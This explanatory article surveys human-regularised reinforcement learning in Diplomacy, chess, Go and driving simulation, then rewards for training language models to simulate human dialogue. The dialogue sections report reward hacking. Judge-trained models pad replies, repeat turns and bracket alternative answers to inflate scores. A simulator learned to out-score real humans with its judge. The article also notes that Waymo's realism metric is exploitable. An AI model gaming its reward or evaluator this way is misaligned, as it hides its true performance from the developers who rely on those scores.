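In games and traffic simulation, engineers can often specify the goal themselves, such as winning the game or reaching the destination without crashing, rather than infer it from people's behaviour. Specifying how people usually pursue that goal is much harder. Engineers therefore give the agent the goal as a task reward and use a model of human behaviour to keep the agent's actions compatible with how people act.

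### Why self-play is not enough

In *self-play*, an agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game is balanced, self-play ideally produces a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate. Many conventions may work equally well, but people use only a few of them. If agents could exchange messages, for example, self-play would almost certainly not lead them to English.

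Two cars meeting on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Nothing in self-play favours either side. The trained agents would always pass one another safely, but in about half of training runs they would settle on the side that local drivers don't use.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there backwards, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Engineers can add reward terms to rule out these habits, but this takes a lot of work. GIGAFLOW, an earlier driving system trained by self-play, needed nine separately tuned terms.

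Experiments with the board game Diplomacy provide evidence of the problem. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and winning without such help is almost impossible. In the "no-press" version, players are not allowed to talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

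Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human data. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single agent based on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly against six agents based on human data. This suggests that DORA had learned conventions incompatible with human ones.

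### Searching near human moves

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the opposite problem, that models cloned from human games predict people's moves well but often play worse than the people they imitate. For example, the strongest of the cloned Maia chess models was trained on games by players rated 1900–1999 on the website Lichess, but it played hundreds of rating points below them in most formats.

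The researchers added *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a program explores possible continuations before it moves. At each position $s$, the search explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\tau(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated result of the move, $\tau$ is its probability under the cloned model, $N$ counts how often the search has already tried it, and $c$ is a weight. The second term favours moves that people are likely to play. After the search, the program chooses each move with probability proportional to $N$. With a large $c$ it plays like the cloned model, and with a small $c$ it plays the move with the highest $Q$. Grill and colleagues had already shown that this procedure approximately maximises the expected result minus a forward KL penalty for departing from $\tau$.

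With 50 explored lines per move, the percentages of human moves predicted correctly were:

| Players | Cloned model alone | With search, best $c$ | With search, smallest $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

In chess, search improved prediction most for the strongest players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. It improved playing strength much more than it improved prediction. At some settings, the agent won over 90% of its games against the cloned model and also predicted human moves better than that model did. The prediction accuracies measure only whether the most probable move was right, but Jacob and colleagues also report a lower cross-entropy after adjusting the search's probabilities, so the whole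 distribution improved as well. They didn't test the agents against people.

Ordinary tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy because players move simultaneously. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed piKL, which computes a policy for every player at once. Each player maximises its expected score $Q$ minus $\lambda$ times the reverse KL divergence from the cloned model $\tau$. Over repeated rounds, each player adjusts to the others' current policies, and its policy approaches the usual optimum for a reverse KL penalty, $\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Scores lie between 0 and 1. If one action is worth 0.01 more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by only about 10% when $\lambda=0.1$, but by a factor of 22,000 when $\lambda=0.001$. At the smaller value, the cloned model mainly affects the choice between actions of almost equal worth.

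With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the cloned model and scored 1.4 times as much as that model against six copies of it. With $\lambda=0.001$, it beat search without a KL penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. A small KL penalty therefore improved play, probably by helping the agent anticipate the other players. DORA's policy predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

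### Modelling others as human while playing to win

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) extended piKL into a training method and tested it with people. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as varying in how closely they follow the cloned model. During search it draws each player's $\lambda$ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own move with $\lambda=0.0001$. It therefore uses the cloned model mainly to predict the other players, and departs from human habits when its search finds an advantage. On the first turn it uses larger values, so that its openings are more varied and closer to human ones.

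The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. An even share of the score would be 14.3%. The results below include a baseline called BRBot, which had learned the best response to six copies of the cloned model. Ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 humans and agents that played at least five games.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
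|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the $\lambda$ values used in training. The margins are one standard error, so we can't conclude from the tournament that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

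Starting self-play from a cloned policy wasn't enough to keep an agent's play human. Another agent, DNVI, started this way, but its predictions of human moves got worse during training. Diplodocus-High's predictions stayed accurate because the KL penalty applied throughout training.

### SPACeR's simulated drivers

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied a similar penalty to driving in 2024. Their method, human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), trains cars by self-play with PPO and penalises KL divergence from a cloned driving policy. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, a slow simulator limited this first attempt to 200 traffic scenes and 140 million steps of experience, which took five days.

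*SPACeR* replaces the cloned policy with a much stronger reference model. The model builds on SMART, which predicts the movements of road users much as a language model predicts tokens. A further round of training called CAT-K, in which the model drives in simulation, makes it better at recovering from its own errors. SPACeR's objective combines three things:

- a task reward for reaching a destination, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road;
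- a likelihood reward, $\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$, for the action the car takes;
- a reverse KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for the difference between the car's action probabilities and the reference model's.

An action is one of 200 tokens, each a short piece of movement lasting 0.2 seconds. The researchers obtained the tokens by clustering recorded trajectories. Because the agent and the reference model use the same tokens, computing the KL divergence only requires adding up 200 terms. During training, the reference model scores the actions the agents have already taken, in a single pass for each batch, so it doesn't have to generate any traffic.

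The researchers trained one small policy for a billion steps on 10,000 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Each simulation lasted eight seconds and contained up to 64 cars controlled by copies of the policy. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths.

The reference model sees the whole scene and its history, whereas each car sees only the present and only objects within 50 metres. The car therefore can't match the reference model when the difference between two situations lies outside its view. Suppose two equally common situations look the same to the car. In one, the reference model accelerates 20% of the time, and in the other 0.01% of the time. A policy that reproduced the average would accelerate 10% of the time. The policy with the lowest average reverse KL instead takes the geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities, rescaled to add up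 to one, and accelerates only 0.5% of the time. This is cautious, but it makes an action that people take fairly often almost disappear. (The example follows from the definition of reverse KL and isn't in the paper.)

On Waymo's realism score, which runs from 0 to 1, the main results for cars were:

| Method | Realism | Distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with task reward only | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
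| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

The distance is the average for the simulated future closest to the recording. SPACeR closed a little over half the realism gap between plain self-play and the best imitation model. Its policy has about 65,000 parameters and simulates 212 scenes a second, compared with 3.2 million parameters and 22.5 scenes a second for the imitation models.

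HR-PPO had both a weaker model of people and a weaker pull towards it, so comparing it with SPACeR doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model's quality. HR-PPO's training became unstable with a KL weight above 0.01, while SPACeR could use weights of up to 1. SPACeR also didn't need a very good reference model. One with only 300,000 parameters and a realism of 0.636 still produced agents that scored 0.732. The researchers conclude that the reference model guides the agents loosely while they learn to drive well from their own experience.

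### Removing the likelihood reward

SPACeR's most useful experiment for judging likelihood rewards trained the agents with different parts of the objective:

| Training signals | Realism | Distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 m |
| Goal and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.05 m |
| Goal and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 m |
| KL penalty, with collision and off-road penalties | 0.74 | 4.73 m |
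| The same, with likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.68 m |

The likelihood reward didn't make the cars more realistic, and it left them further from the recorded paths than training with no human signal. The KL penalty produced almost all of the improvement. With it, the cars no longer needed a reward for reaching a destination, and adding the likelihood reward made no visible difference. In theory, the likelihood reward sharpens the policy beyond the human distribution, but a small sharpening might not show in a score rounded to two decimal places. When the researchers simulated pedestrians and cyclists, removing the KL penalty reduced realism from 0.729 to 0.607.

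They attribute the weak effect of the likelihood reward to the variety of human driving, since a reward for the most likely action gives little information about the other actions a human driver might take. The incentive to seek predictable situations may also have contributed.

The training curves show the collapse that the theory predicts. When the researchers used the likelihood reward without the KL penalty, the average log-likelihood of the agents' actions rose steadily while the entropy of their policy fell. The KL penalty also raised the log-likelihood, but entropy stayed higher than it did without the penalty.

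The effect of this loss of variety on measured realism depends on how engineers choose actions from the trained policy. In *top-1* selection, the agent always takes its most probable action. In *top-5* sampling, it draws at random from its five most probable actions, in proportion to their probabilities. The likelihood reward slightly improved realism under top-1 selection but reduced it under top-5 sampling, whereas the KL penalty improved it under both.

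The yellow-light example shows why top-1 selection hides the collapse. A perfect imitator brakes with probability 60%, so under top-1 selection it brakes every time, just like an agent whose policy has collapsed to braking. The two differ only when they sample their actions. Top-5 sampling reveals more of the difference, but it excludes 195 of the 200 tokens at every step, so it can't show whether an agent reproduces rare human actions at the right rate.

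The researchers also used SPACeR's traffic to test 38 driving programs. The programs' scores in SPACeR's traffic correlated less with their scores in replayed traffic than their scores in CAT-K's traffic did. The researchers take this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more to the program under test. That is plausible, because replayed cars don't react at all, but unrealistic traffic could also lower the correlation.

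### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data this approach needs. They call their method "spiced" self-play because a small amount of human data greatly changes the behaviour. They cloned a policy, called the *anchor*, from 200 nine-second recordings of people driving Waymo's cars, or 30 minutes in total. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The task reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

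The method has no likelihood reward, and it penalises the forward KL, from the anchor to the agent, whereas SPACeR penalises the reverse. A forward penalty does little to exclude actions that people never take, so the agent depends on the task reward to avoid the dangerous ones. Cloning also minimises a forward KL, but this method applies the penalty in states that the agent reaches.

The researchers tested one controlled car at a time in 10,000 new scenes, with all other road users following their recordings:

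| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Trips completed without either kind of failure | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 0.680 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.725 |
| SMART with CAT-K training | At least 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% | 0.755 |

(The fifth column counts any collision, whoever caused it. SMART's low figure there comes mostly from trips that ended short of the destination. The realism scores come from a separate evaluation.)

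The human data reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the proportion of successful trips hardly changed. The spiced agents drove more like people. They took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, while agents trained by self-play alone rushed through in 38. The average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The remaining collisions were also less violent, with a maximum impact of 7.4 metres a second instead of 14.8.

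Using 30 hours of human data instead of 30 minutes brought little further benefit. The at-fault collision rate was 0.8%, within the margin of error of the 30-minute result. The human model used as the anchor drove badly on its own, completing only 37% of trips in the same kind of test. Like the SPACeR agent trained with the weakest reference model, this agent seems to have learned to drive competently from the task reward and taken its style from the human model.

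The thirty minutes include only the driving that the anchor copied. The self-play stage also used road maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. When this stage used only 10 scenes, the agents caused collisions in 14% of tests, so an engineer with half an hour of recordings but no large collection of such scenes couldn't expect the same results.

### Partners that cannot react

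Replayed road users are poor substitutes for people because they can't respond to the agent. They will drive into the back of a car that slows down sooner than the original driver did, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. The test also measures only whether the agent can fit into traffic that doesn't react to it, not whether the agent and other drivers can adjust to each other.

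Tests with recordings can be misleading, as one of their experiments shows. They trained some agents directly against recordings instead of by self-play. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of tests with recordings, a lower rate than any spiced agent, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests with copies of themselves. These agents had learned to avoid cars that follow a fixed path and were less prepared for cars that responded.

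The researchers also picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often:

| Training | At-fault collisions with recordings | At-fault collisions with rule-based cars | Successful trips with rule-based cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 2.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

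The rule-based cars react to the car in front by keeping a safe distance, though not necessarily as people would. With these cars, human data still reduced collisions but didn't increase the number of successful trips. The paper says that spiced self-play kept its earlier leads over self-play alone and SMART on the difficult scenes. According to its figures, the lead over self-play alone held, but the lead over SMART almost vanished.

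Diplodocus faced a harder test because the people in its tournament could respond to its moves and exploit them. Neither SPACeR nor spiced self-play has comparable evidence from human drivers.

Comparing the two driving methods also doesn't show which KL direction is better, because they differ in their reference models, action sets and amount of training. Jacob and colleagues used forward KL in chess and Go and reverse KL in Diplomacy, and found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

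### How Waymo scores realism

All these driving results depend on how well Waymo's realism score measures similarity to human behaviour. Montali and colleagues wanted to measure how probable a recorded scene is under the simulator, but a scene with up to 128 road users over eight seconds has too many dimensions to estimate this directly. The challenge instead scores nine features, which cover kinematics (including speed and acceleration), interactions (including collisions and the distance to the nearest object) and the map (including leaving the road).

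Let $\hat q$ be the probability that a feature's histogram, built from the 32 simulated futures, gives to the recorded value. As *SPACeR* describes it, the score for one road user over $N$ time steps is

$$m=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\hat q(x_t)\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the recorded value at step $t$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. The organisers average it over road users and scenes, then combine the features into one weighted score.

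Even a perfect imitator cannot score 1, because people vary. A worse imitator can also score higher than a perfect one, because the formula takes the exponential for each driver before averaging over drivers. Suppose the only feature is what a driver does at a yellow light, with one decision per driver. A perfect imitator gives the recorded action a probability of 0.6 for 60% of drivers, 0.3 for 30% and 0.1 for 10%, so its average score is 0.46. An agent that always brakes scores 1 for the 60% of drivers who braked and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.60.

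If each driver instead made many independent decisions, the perfect imitator would score about 0.41 and the agent that always brakes would score close to zero. Real features lie between these cases. A car's speed changes over eight seconds, but whether it collides is a single outcome. The score therefore often rewards variety, as the top-5 results suggest, but it doesn't guarantee that matching people exactly earns the most. An agent trained directly on the score could exploit this. (The calculation follows from the formula and isn't in the paper.)

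*SPACeR* reports two other faults. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car drove straight on without leaving the road. This was reasonable, but it received a low map score. The problem is less serious than it looks, since a recording can contain only one of the things a driver might have done. If most drivers go straight on in such places, the agent recovers the loss in other scenes. It should score lower only if it turns too rarely overall.

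The second fault is that sensor errors make some recorded cars appear to hit each other or run off the road. In these scenes, a simulated car that drives safely scores lower than one that repeats the false collision. Averaging over more scenes wouldn't correct this, because the errors are part of the distribution used as the standard for human driving.

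## Training language models to simulate people

A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible reply, so developers can compute the probability of what a person said and use it as a training reward. In contrast, the organisers of Waymo's traffic simulation challenge can only estimate how probable a recorded scene is under a simulator.

The task is to predict the next thing a person says. The model receives a context $x$, which is the conversation so far and sometimes other messages by the same person, and writes a reply. The training data contain one real reply, $y$, for each context. Developers have tried three rewards:

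- **Similarity.** A second language model, the *judge*, compares the model's reply with the real one and scores how much of its content the reply captures.
- **Log-probability of the human response.** The reward is $\log p_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training.
- **A verdict on which reply is human.** The judge sees both replies without labels and decides which one the person wrote.

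Suppose someone says their cat has run away, and 60% of people respond with sympathy while 40% ask a question. (These figures and the scores below are invented.) A judge gives a similarity of 1 to two replies of the same kind and 0.2 to replies of different kinds. On average, copying the human mixture earns 0.62 and always responding with sympathy earns 0.68. A longer reply that expresses sympathy *and* asks a question might have a similarity of 0.8 to either kind, so it would earn 0.80. The similarity reward therefore favours replies that cover everything a person might have said, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

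The log-probability reward has the opposite effect. A model that copies the human mixture of replies gets an average reward of −0.67, while one that always responds with sympathy gets minus infinity because it gives zero probability to 40% of the real replies.

### Log-probability with hidden reasoning

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, might help a model work out what a person wants before predicting their words. But recordings of conversations contain only what people said, so there are no human thoughts to copy. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, treat the thought $z$ as a *latent variable*, a quantity that affects the data but doesn't appear in them. The probability of the real reply is then an average over all the thoughts the model might write:

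$$p_\theta(y|x)=\sum_z p_\theta(z|x)\,p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

Nobody can add up every possible thought, and Gandhi and colleagues say that maximising this quantity directly is unstable. They use a lower bound instead. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (*Jensen's inequality*), so

$$\log p_\theta(y|x)\;\ge\;\sum_z p_\theta(z|x)\log p_\theta(y|x,z)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

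Suppose the model writes one of two thoughts, each half the time, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The overall probability is 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39. The bound is the average of the logarithms of 0.4 and 0.1, which are −0.92 and −2.30, so it is −1.61.

The parameters affect $\mathcal{L}$ in two ways, by changing which thoughts the model writes and by changing how probable the reply is after each thought. Applying the product rule gives one term for each:

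$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\sum_z p_\theta(z|x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x,z)+\sum_z \log p_\theta(y|x,z)\,\nabla p_\theta(z|x)$$

Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, both sums are averages over thoughts that the model can sample:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x,z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(\log p_\theta(y|x,z)-b\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z|x)\big]$$

The first term is behavioural cloning with the thought added to the context, and it raises the probability of the person's words. The second is reinforcement learning on the thoughts, with the log-probability of the human response as the reward. The constant $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise but doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all thoughts add up to one. With $b$ at −1.61, the first thought in the example has a net reward of +0.69 and the second −0.69, so the model learns to write the first more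 often.

The words scored by this reward come from a person, so the model can't change them. This avoids the collapse seen when Rita and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the likelihood of its own text. In a given context, a thought's average reward over human replies is the negative entropy of those replies minus the forward KL divergence from their distribution to the model's. The entropy is the same for every thought, so the best thought is the one that brings the distribution of the model's replies closest to that of people's replies.

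The bound has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose people sympathise 60% of the time and otherwise ask a question. A model might choose between the two in its thought, also picking sympathy 60% of the time, and then follow that choice 98% of the time. Its replies would be sympathetic 59.6% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. But when its thought picks a different option from the person's, the model gives the real reply a probability of only 0.02. The bound averages −1.89 for this model, compared with −0.67 for one whose thoughts leave the choice open. Training on the bound therefore discourages thoughts that settle on one of several intentions a person could have, even though people may well settle on an intention before they speak.

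Averaging the probabilities over several thoughts before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. JEPO, an earlier method, does this with four thoughts at a time.

### Why the logarithm matters for long replies

Developers could also reward the raw probability $p_\theta(y|x,z)$, which is the chance that the model reproduces the real reply word for word. This makes it a natural choice for mathematics problems with short answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on short and long answers.

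For long answers, the raw probability is too small to be a useful reward. If a reply has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, its probability is $e^{-150}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-66}$. A better thought that adds 0.1 to every token's log-probability makes the reply 22,000 times as probable, but raises the raw reward by only about $10^{-61}$, while the log-probability reward rises by 10. The training algorithm that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used subtracts the average reward without rescaling the differences, so a change of $10^{-61}$ has no effect on the model.

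The raw probability also has the same weakness as other fixed rewards. Averaged over people, it is linear in the model's probabilities, so it favours always giving the most common reply. In the cat example, copying the human mixture earns 0.52 and always responding with sympathy earns 0.60. (This follows from the definition and isn't in the paper.)

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models with about three billion parameters on two sets of long answers, one of responses to general instructions and the other of mathematical proofs. The figures are average log-probabilities per token of the reference answers:

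| Model and data | Before training | Raw probability | Log-probability | Supervised training, no thoughts | Tokens per thought, before and after log-probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | −1.35 | −1.58 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 134 → 14 |
| Llama, proofs | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, instructions | −1.40 | −1.30 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 84 → 17 |
| Qwen, proofs | −1.18 | −1.19 | −1.02 | −1.02 | 226 → 5 |

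The log-probability reward worked in all four cases, but it only matched ordinary supervised training, possibly because the models almost stopped writing thoughts (the remaining tokens in the last column include formatting). Before training, longer thoughts tended to go with a lower log-probability for the answer, so the reward would push the models towards shorter thoughts. Penalties that kept the thoughts long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, and they note that JEPO beat supervised training on long answers when training ran about ten times as long.

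Reasoning did help on mathematics problems with short answers. On one set, Llama's average log-probability was −0.68 with the log-probability reward, −0.97 with supervised training and −1.32 with the raw-probability reward. The two rewards led to similar accuracy when the model always chose its most probable token. When it sampled its answers, the model trained on log-probability was right less often (35% against 41%) because it gave more probability to alternatives. Spreading probability this way is a disadvantage in mathematics but is necessary for simulating people.

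### Log-probability against a small judge

Gandhi and colleagues tested these ideas on DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 two-person conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. They split the training conversations at every turn to get 76,052 examples. They then trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, in four ways. Two used the log-probability of the human response, one with hidden reasoning and one without, which is ordinary supervised training. The other two used a judge, again with and without reasoning.

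The judge was another copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. It gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity in meaning to the real reply and one for including all of the real reply's information. The researchers also considered scoring intention and style. But on 50 examples, even the scores from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings on those two measures, compared with more than 0.5 on the two they kept.

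The researchers tested the trained models by measuring the log-probability each assigned to real replies it had not seen. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and could declare a tie.

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
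| Log-probability with hidden reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |

Judge training clearly failed. The judge's scores rose throughout, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without, but the models gave the real replies a lower probability than before training. The models' own replies were long and overly accommodating. They learned to restate details of the conversation, ask unnecessary questions and repeat recent turns word for word. They also put several alternative replies in brackets, which made it more likely that one would resemble the real reply, which they couldn't see. Filtering out the simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length didn't solve the problem, because the models found other tricks.

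The figure of −10.2 may exaggerate how much worse reasoning made the model. If the model settles on a particular long reply while reasoning, it assigns a very low probability to anything else a person might say, as in the example of the model that decides in advance. But a model that never wins a comparison is a poor simulator regardless of its log-probability.

The evidence that reasoning improves the log-probability method is less clear. The gain in log-probability, from −1.72 to −1.24, is large. Scoring with sampled thoughts tends to understate the true log-probability, so the comparison isn't biased in favour of reasoning. But the gain in win rate amounts to only five of the 200 judgments per model, and each win rate has a standard error of around 3.5 percentage points, so the annotators' choices don't show that reasoning helped.

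Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether Gandhi and colleagues' model was still reasoning by the end of training. Turns in everyday conversation are short, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that thoughts helped in that case, but Gandhi and colleagues don't report how long their model's thoughts were. One of their examples does suggest some social understanding. A child is ill at home, and the supervised model, speaking as the mother, suggests that the child should go to the doctor. The model with reasoning has the mother call the doctor and stay at home. This reply is believable, although in the recording the mother offers to take the child to the doctor.

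### Rewarding replies that pass for human

A reward for matching the recorded reply penalises other believable replies. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards replies that are hard to tell from real ones. The reward is named after the Turing test, which a machine passes if an evaluator can't tell its answers from a person's.

Their simulator, built on the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, imitates a particular person. Its input includes several of the person's earlier conversations and a short description of their habits, written by another language model. The researchers used messages from 1,288 people chatting with AI assistants and 1,282 Reddit users. They tested the simulator on people who were not in the training data, and the Reddit test also used two forums that were left out of training.

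The judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has about 397 billion parameters. It sees the person's history, the context and both replies in random order. It scores each reply on whether it responds to the right thing, whether its aim is plausible for this person, and whether the style fits. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as sounding like an AI assistant, and converts the difference between the two replies into a rating $s$ from 1 (the real reply is certainly the human one) to 7 (the model's is). A rating of 4 means that the judge can't tell. The reward is

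$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

In one training example, an assistant has explained where rain comes from and offered to describe the water cycle. The real person asks "is it safe to drink the rain", while the simulator asks what the water cycle is. The judge scores the simulator's question slightly higher for relevance but prefers the real one overall. The main reason it gives is that the person types in lower case and often omits question marks, though in fact six of the person's seven earlier messages end in a question mark and five begin with a capital letter. The rating is 3, so the reward is 0.33.

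Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because, in early experiments, their simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated much more human than the real ones. They also penalise replies that are too short or too long compared with the real one. On chat, for example, the penalty starts below 60% and above 140% of the real length.

They compared this method, Turing-RL, with three others. SFT-Init is a supervised model that also served as the starting point for the rest. Sim-RL rewards similarity to the real reply, and Logprob-RL rewards the log-probability of the human response. For the first three, 360 participants read a person's history and chose which of two replies that person had written. Each percentage below comes from 600 judgments about 100 people, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals:

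| Model | Chosen over the real reply, chat | Chosen over the real reply, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Init | 49% ± 6 | 41% ± 5 |
| Sim-RL | 50% ± 6 | 52% ± 5 |
| Turing-RL | 57% ± 5 | 50% ± 5 |

On chat, Turing-RL did better than SFT-Init ($p=0.044$) and Sim-RL ($p=0.022$). On Reddit, it did better than SFT-Init ($p=0.0095$) but not Sim-RL ($p=0.61$). After correcting for four tests, which requires $p$ below 0.0125, only the Reddit improvement over SFT-Init is significant. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as confirming broad trends, especially on Reddit, where participants took longer to decide.

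An automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured Turing-RL more strongly than the participants did. It rated Turing-RL's replies as the most human-like on both datasets, and Turing-RL also scored highest of the three models in the table on conversations from an unrelated collection of customer requests. But Sonnet used the same kinds of criteria as the training judge, so its scores are less independent than the participants' choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that matching content and seeming human are different things. The participants' choices support this on chat but not on Reddit.

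### Why the two studies disagree

Gandhi and colleagues advise developers to use log-probability and avoid judges, while Wang and colleagues favour a judge over log-probability. The studies tested different versions of both methods, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Gandhi and colleagues used a judge no larger than the model being trained to score similarity. Wang and colleagues used one about 50 times as large as their simulator to compare the two replies for signs of human authorship. Gandhi and colleagues report that the tricks their models learned worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. This suggests that some of the failure came from the judge's weakness.

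Sim-RL also rewards similarity, but its replies did about as well as real ones with human participants, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models never won. Sim-RL started from a model that had already learned to write like users, while Gandhi and colleagues trained theirs directly from an assistant. Sim-RL's judge also had instructions to penalise irrelevant additions and give zero to replies that copied the context or sounded like an assistant. Similarity rewards therefore don't always lead to the failure Gandhi and colleagues found, though we can't tell which of these differences prevented it.

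Wang and colleagues' log-probability baseline, Logprob-RL, also differs from the method Gandhi and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues dropped the supervised term, the first of the two in the gradient, because training was more stable without it. The remaining term teaches the model which thoughts to write, but raises the probability of the person's words only indirectly. This can be enough for short answers. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) used a log-likelihood reward without a supervised term and raised average accuracy on four general-knowledge tests from 31% to 37%. Imitating how someone writes depends much more on the exact words. Logprob-RL started from a supervised model, but Gandhi and colleagues' model kept learning from human replies throughout training.

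Wang and colleagues also left Logprob-RL out of the human study because it had done worse than Sim-RL and Turing-RL with the automatic judge. As a result, no human has compared Turing-RL with either version of the log-probability method.

The win rates from the two studies aren't comparable because Gandhi and colleagues asked which reply was more appropriate, while Wang and colleagues asked which one a particular person had written. A polite, sensible reply could win under the first question and lose under the second if the person was usually blunt. The supervised models are the closest to a common method, and they did fairly well in both studies, with win rates of 47% on DailyDialog, 49% on chat and 41% on Reddit. Most of the improvements over supervised training in both studies are small compared with the uncertainty in these figures.

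### What a frozen judge rewards

A perfect imitator wins exactly half the time, because its replies come from the same distribution as the real ones and no judge, human or artificial, has a systematic reason to prefer either. A win rate above 50% therefore misses the target. Participants chose Turing-RL's chat replies 57% of the time, so they were responding to some difference between the simulator and real users. Sonnet's average rating for the chat simulator, about 4.3, also slightly favoured the simulator.

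A win rate of 50% doesn't show that the distributions match, either. In the cat example, suppose the judge always picks the more common kind of reply as the human one. A model that always responds with sympathy ties with the 60% of people who do the same and beats the 40% who ask a question. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 70%. If the judge had instead learned that this model never asks questions, it would identify every question as human, and the model's win rate would fall to 30%.

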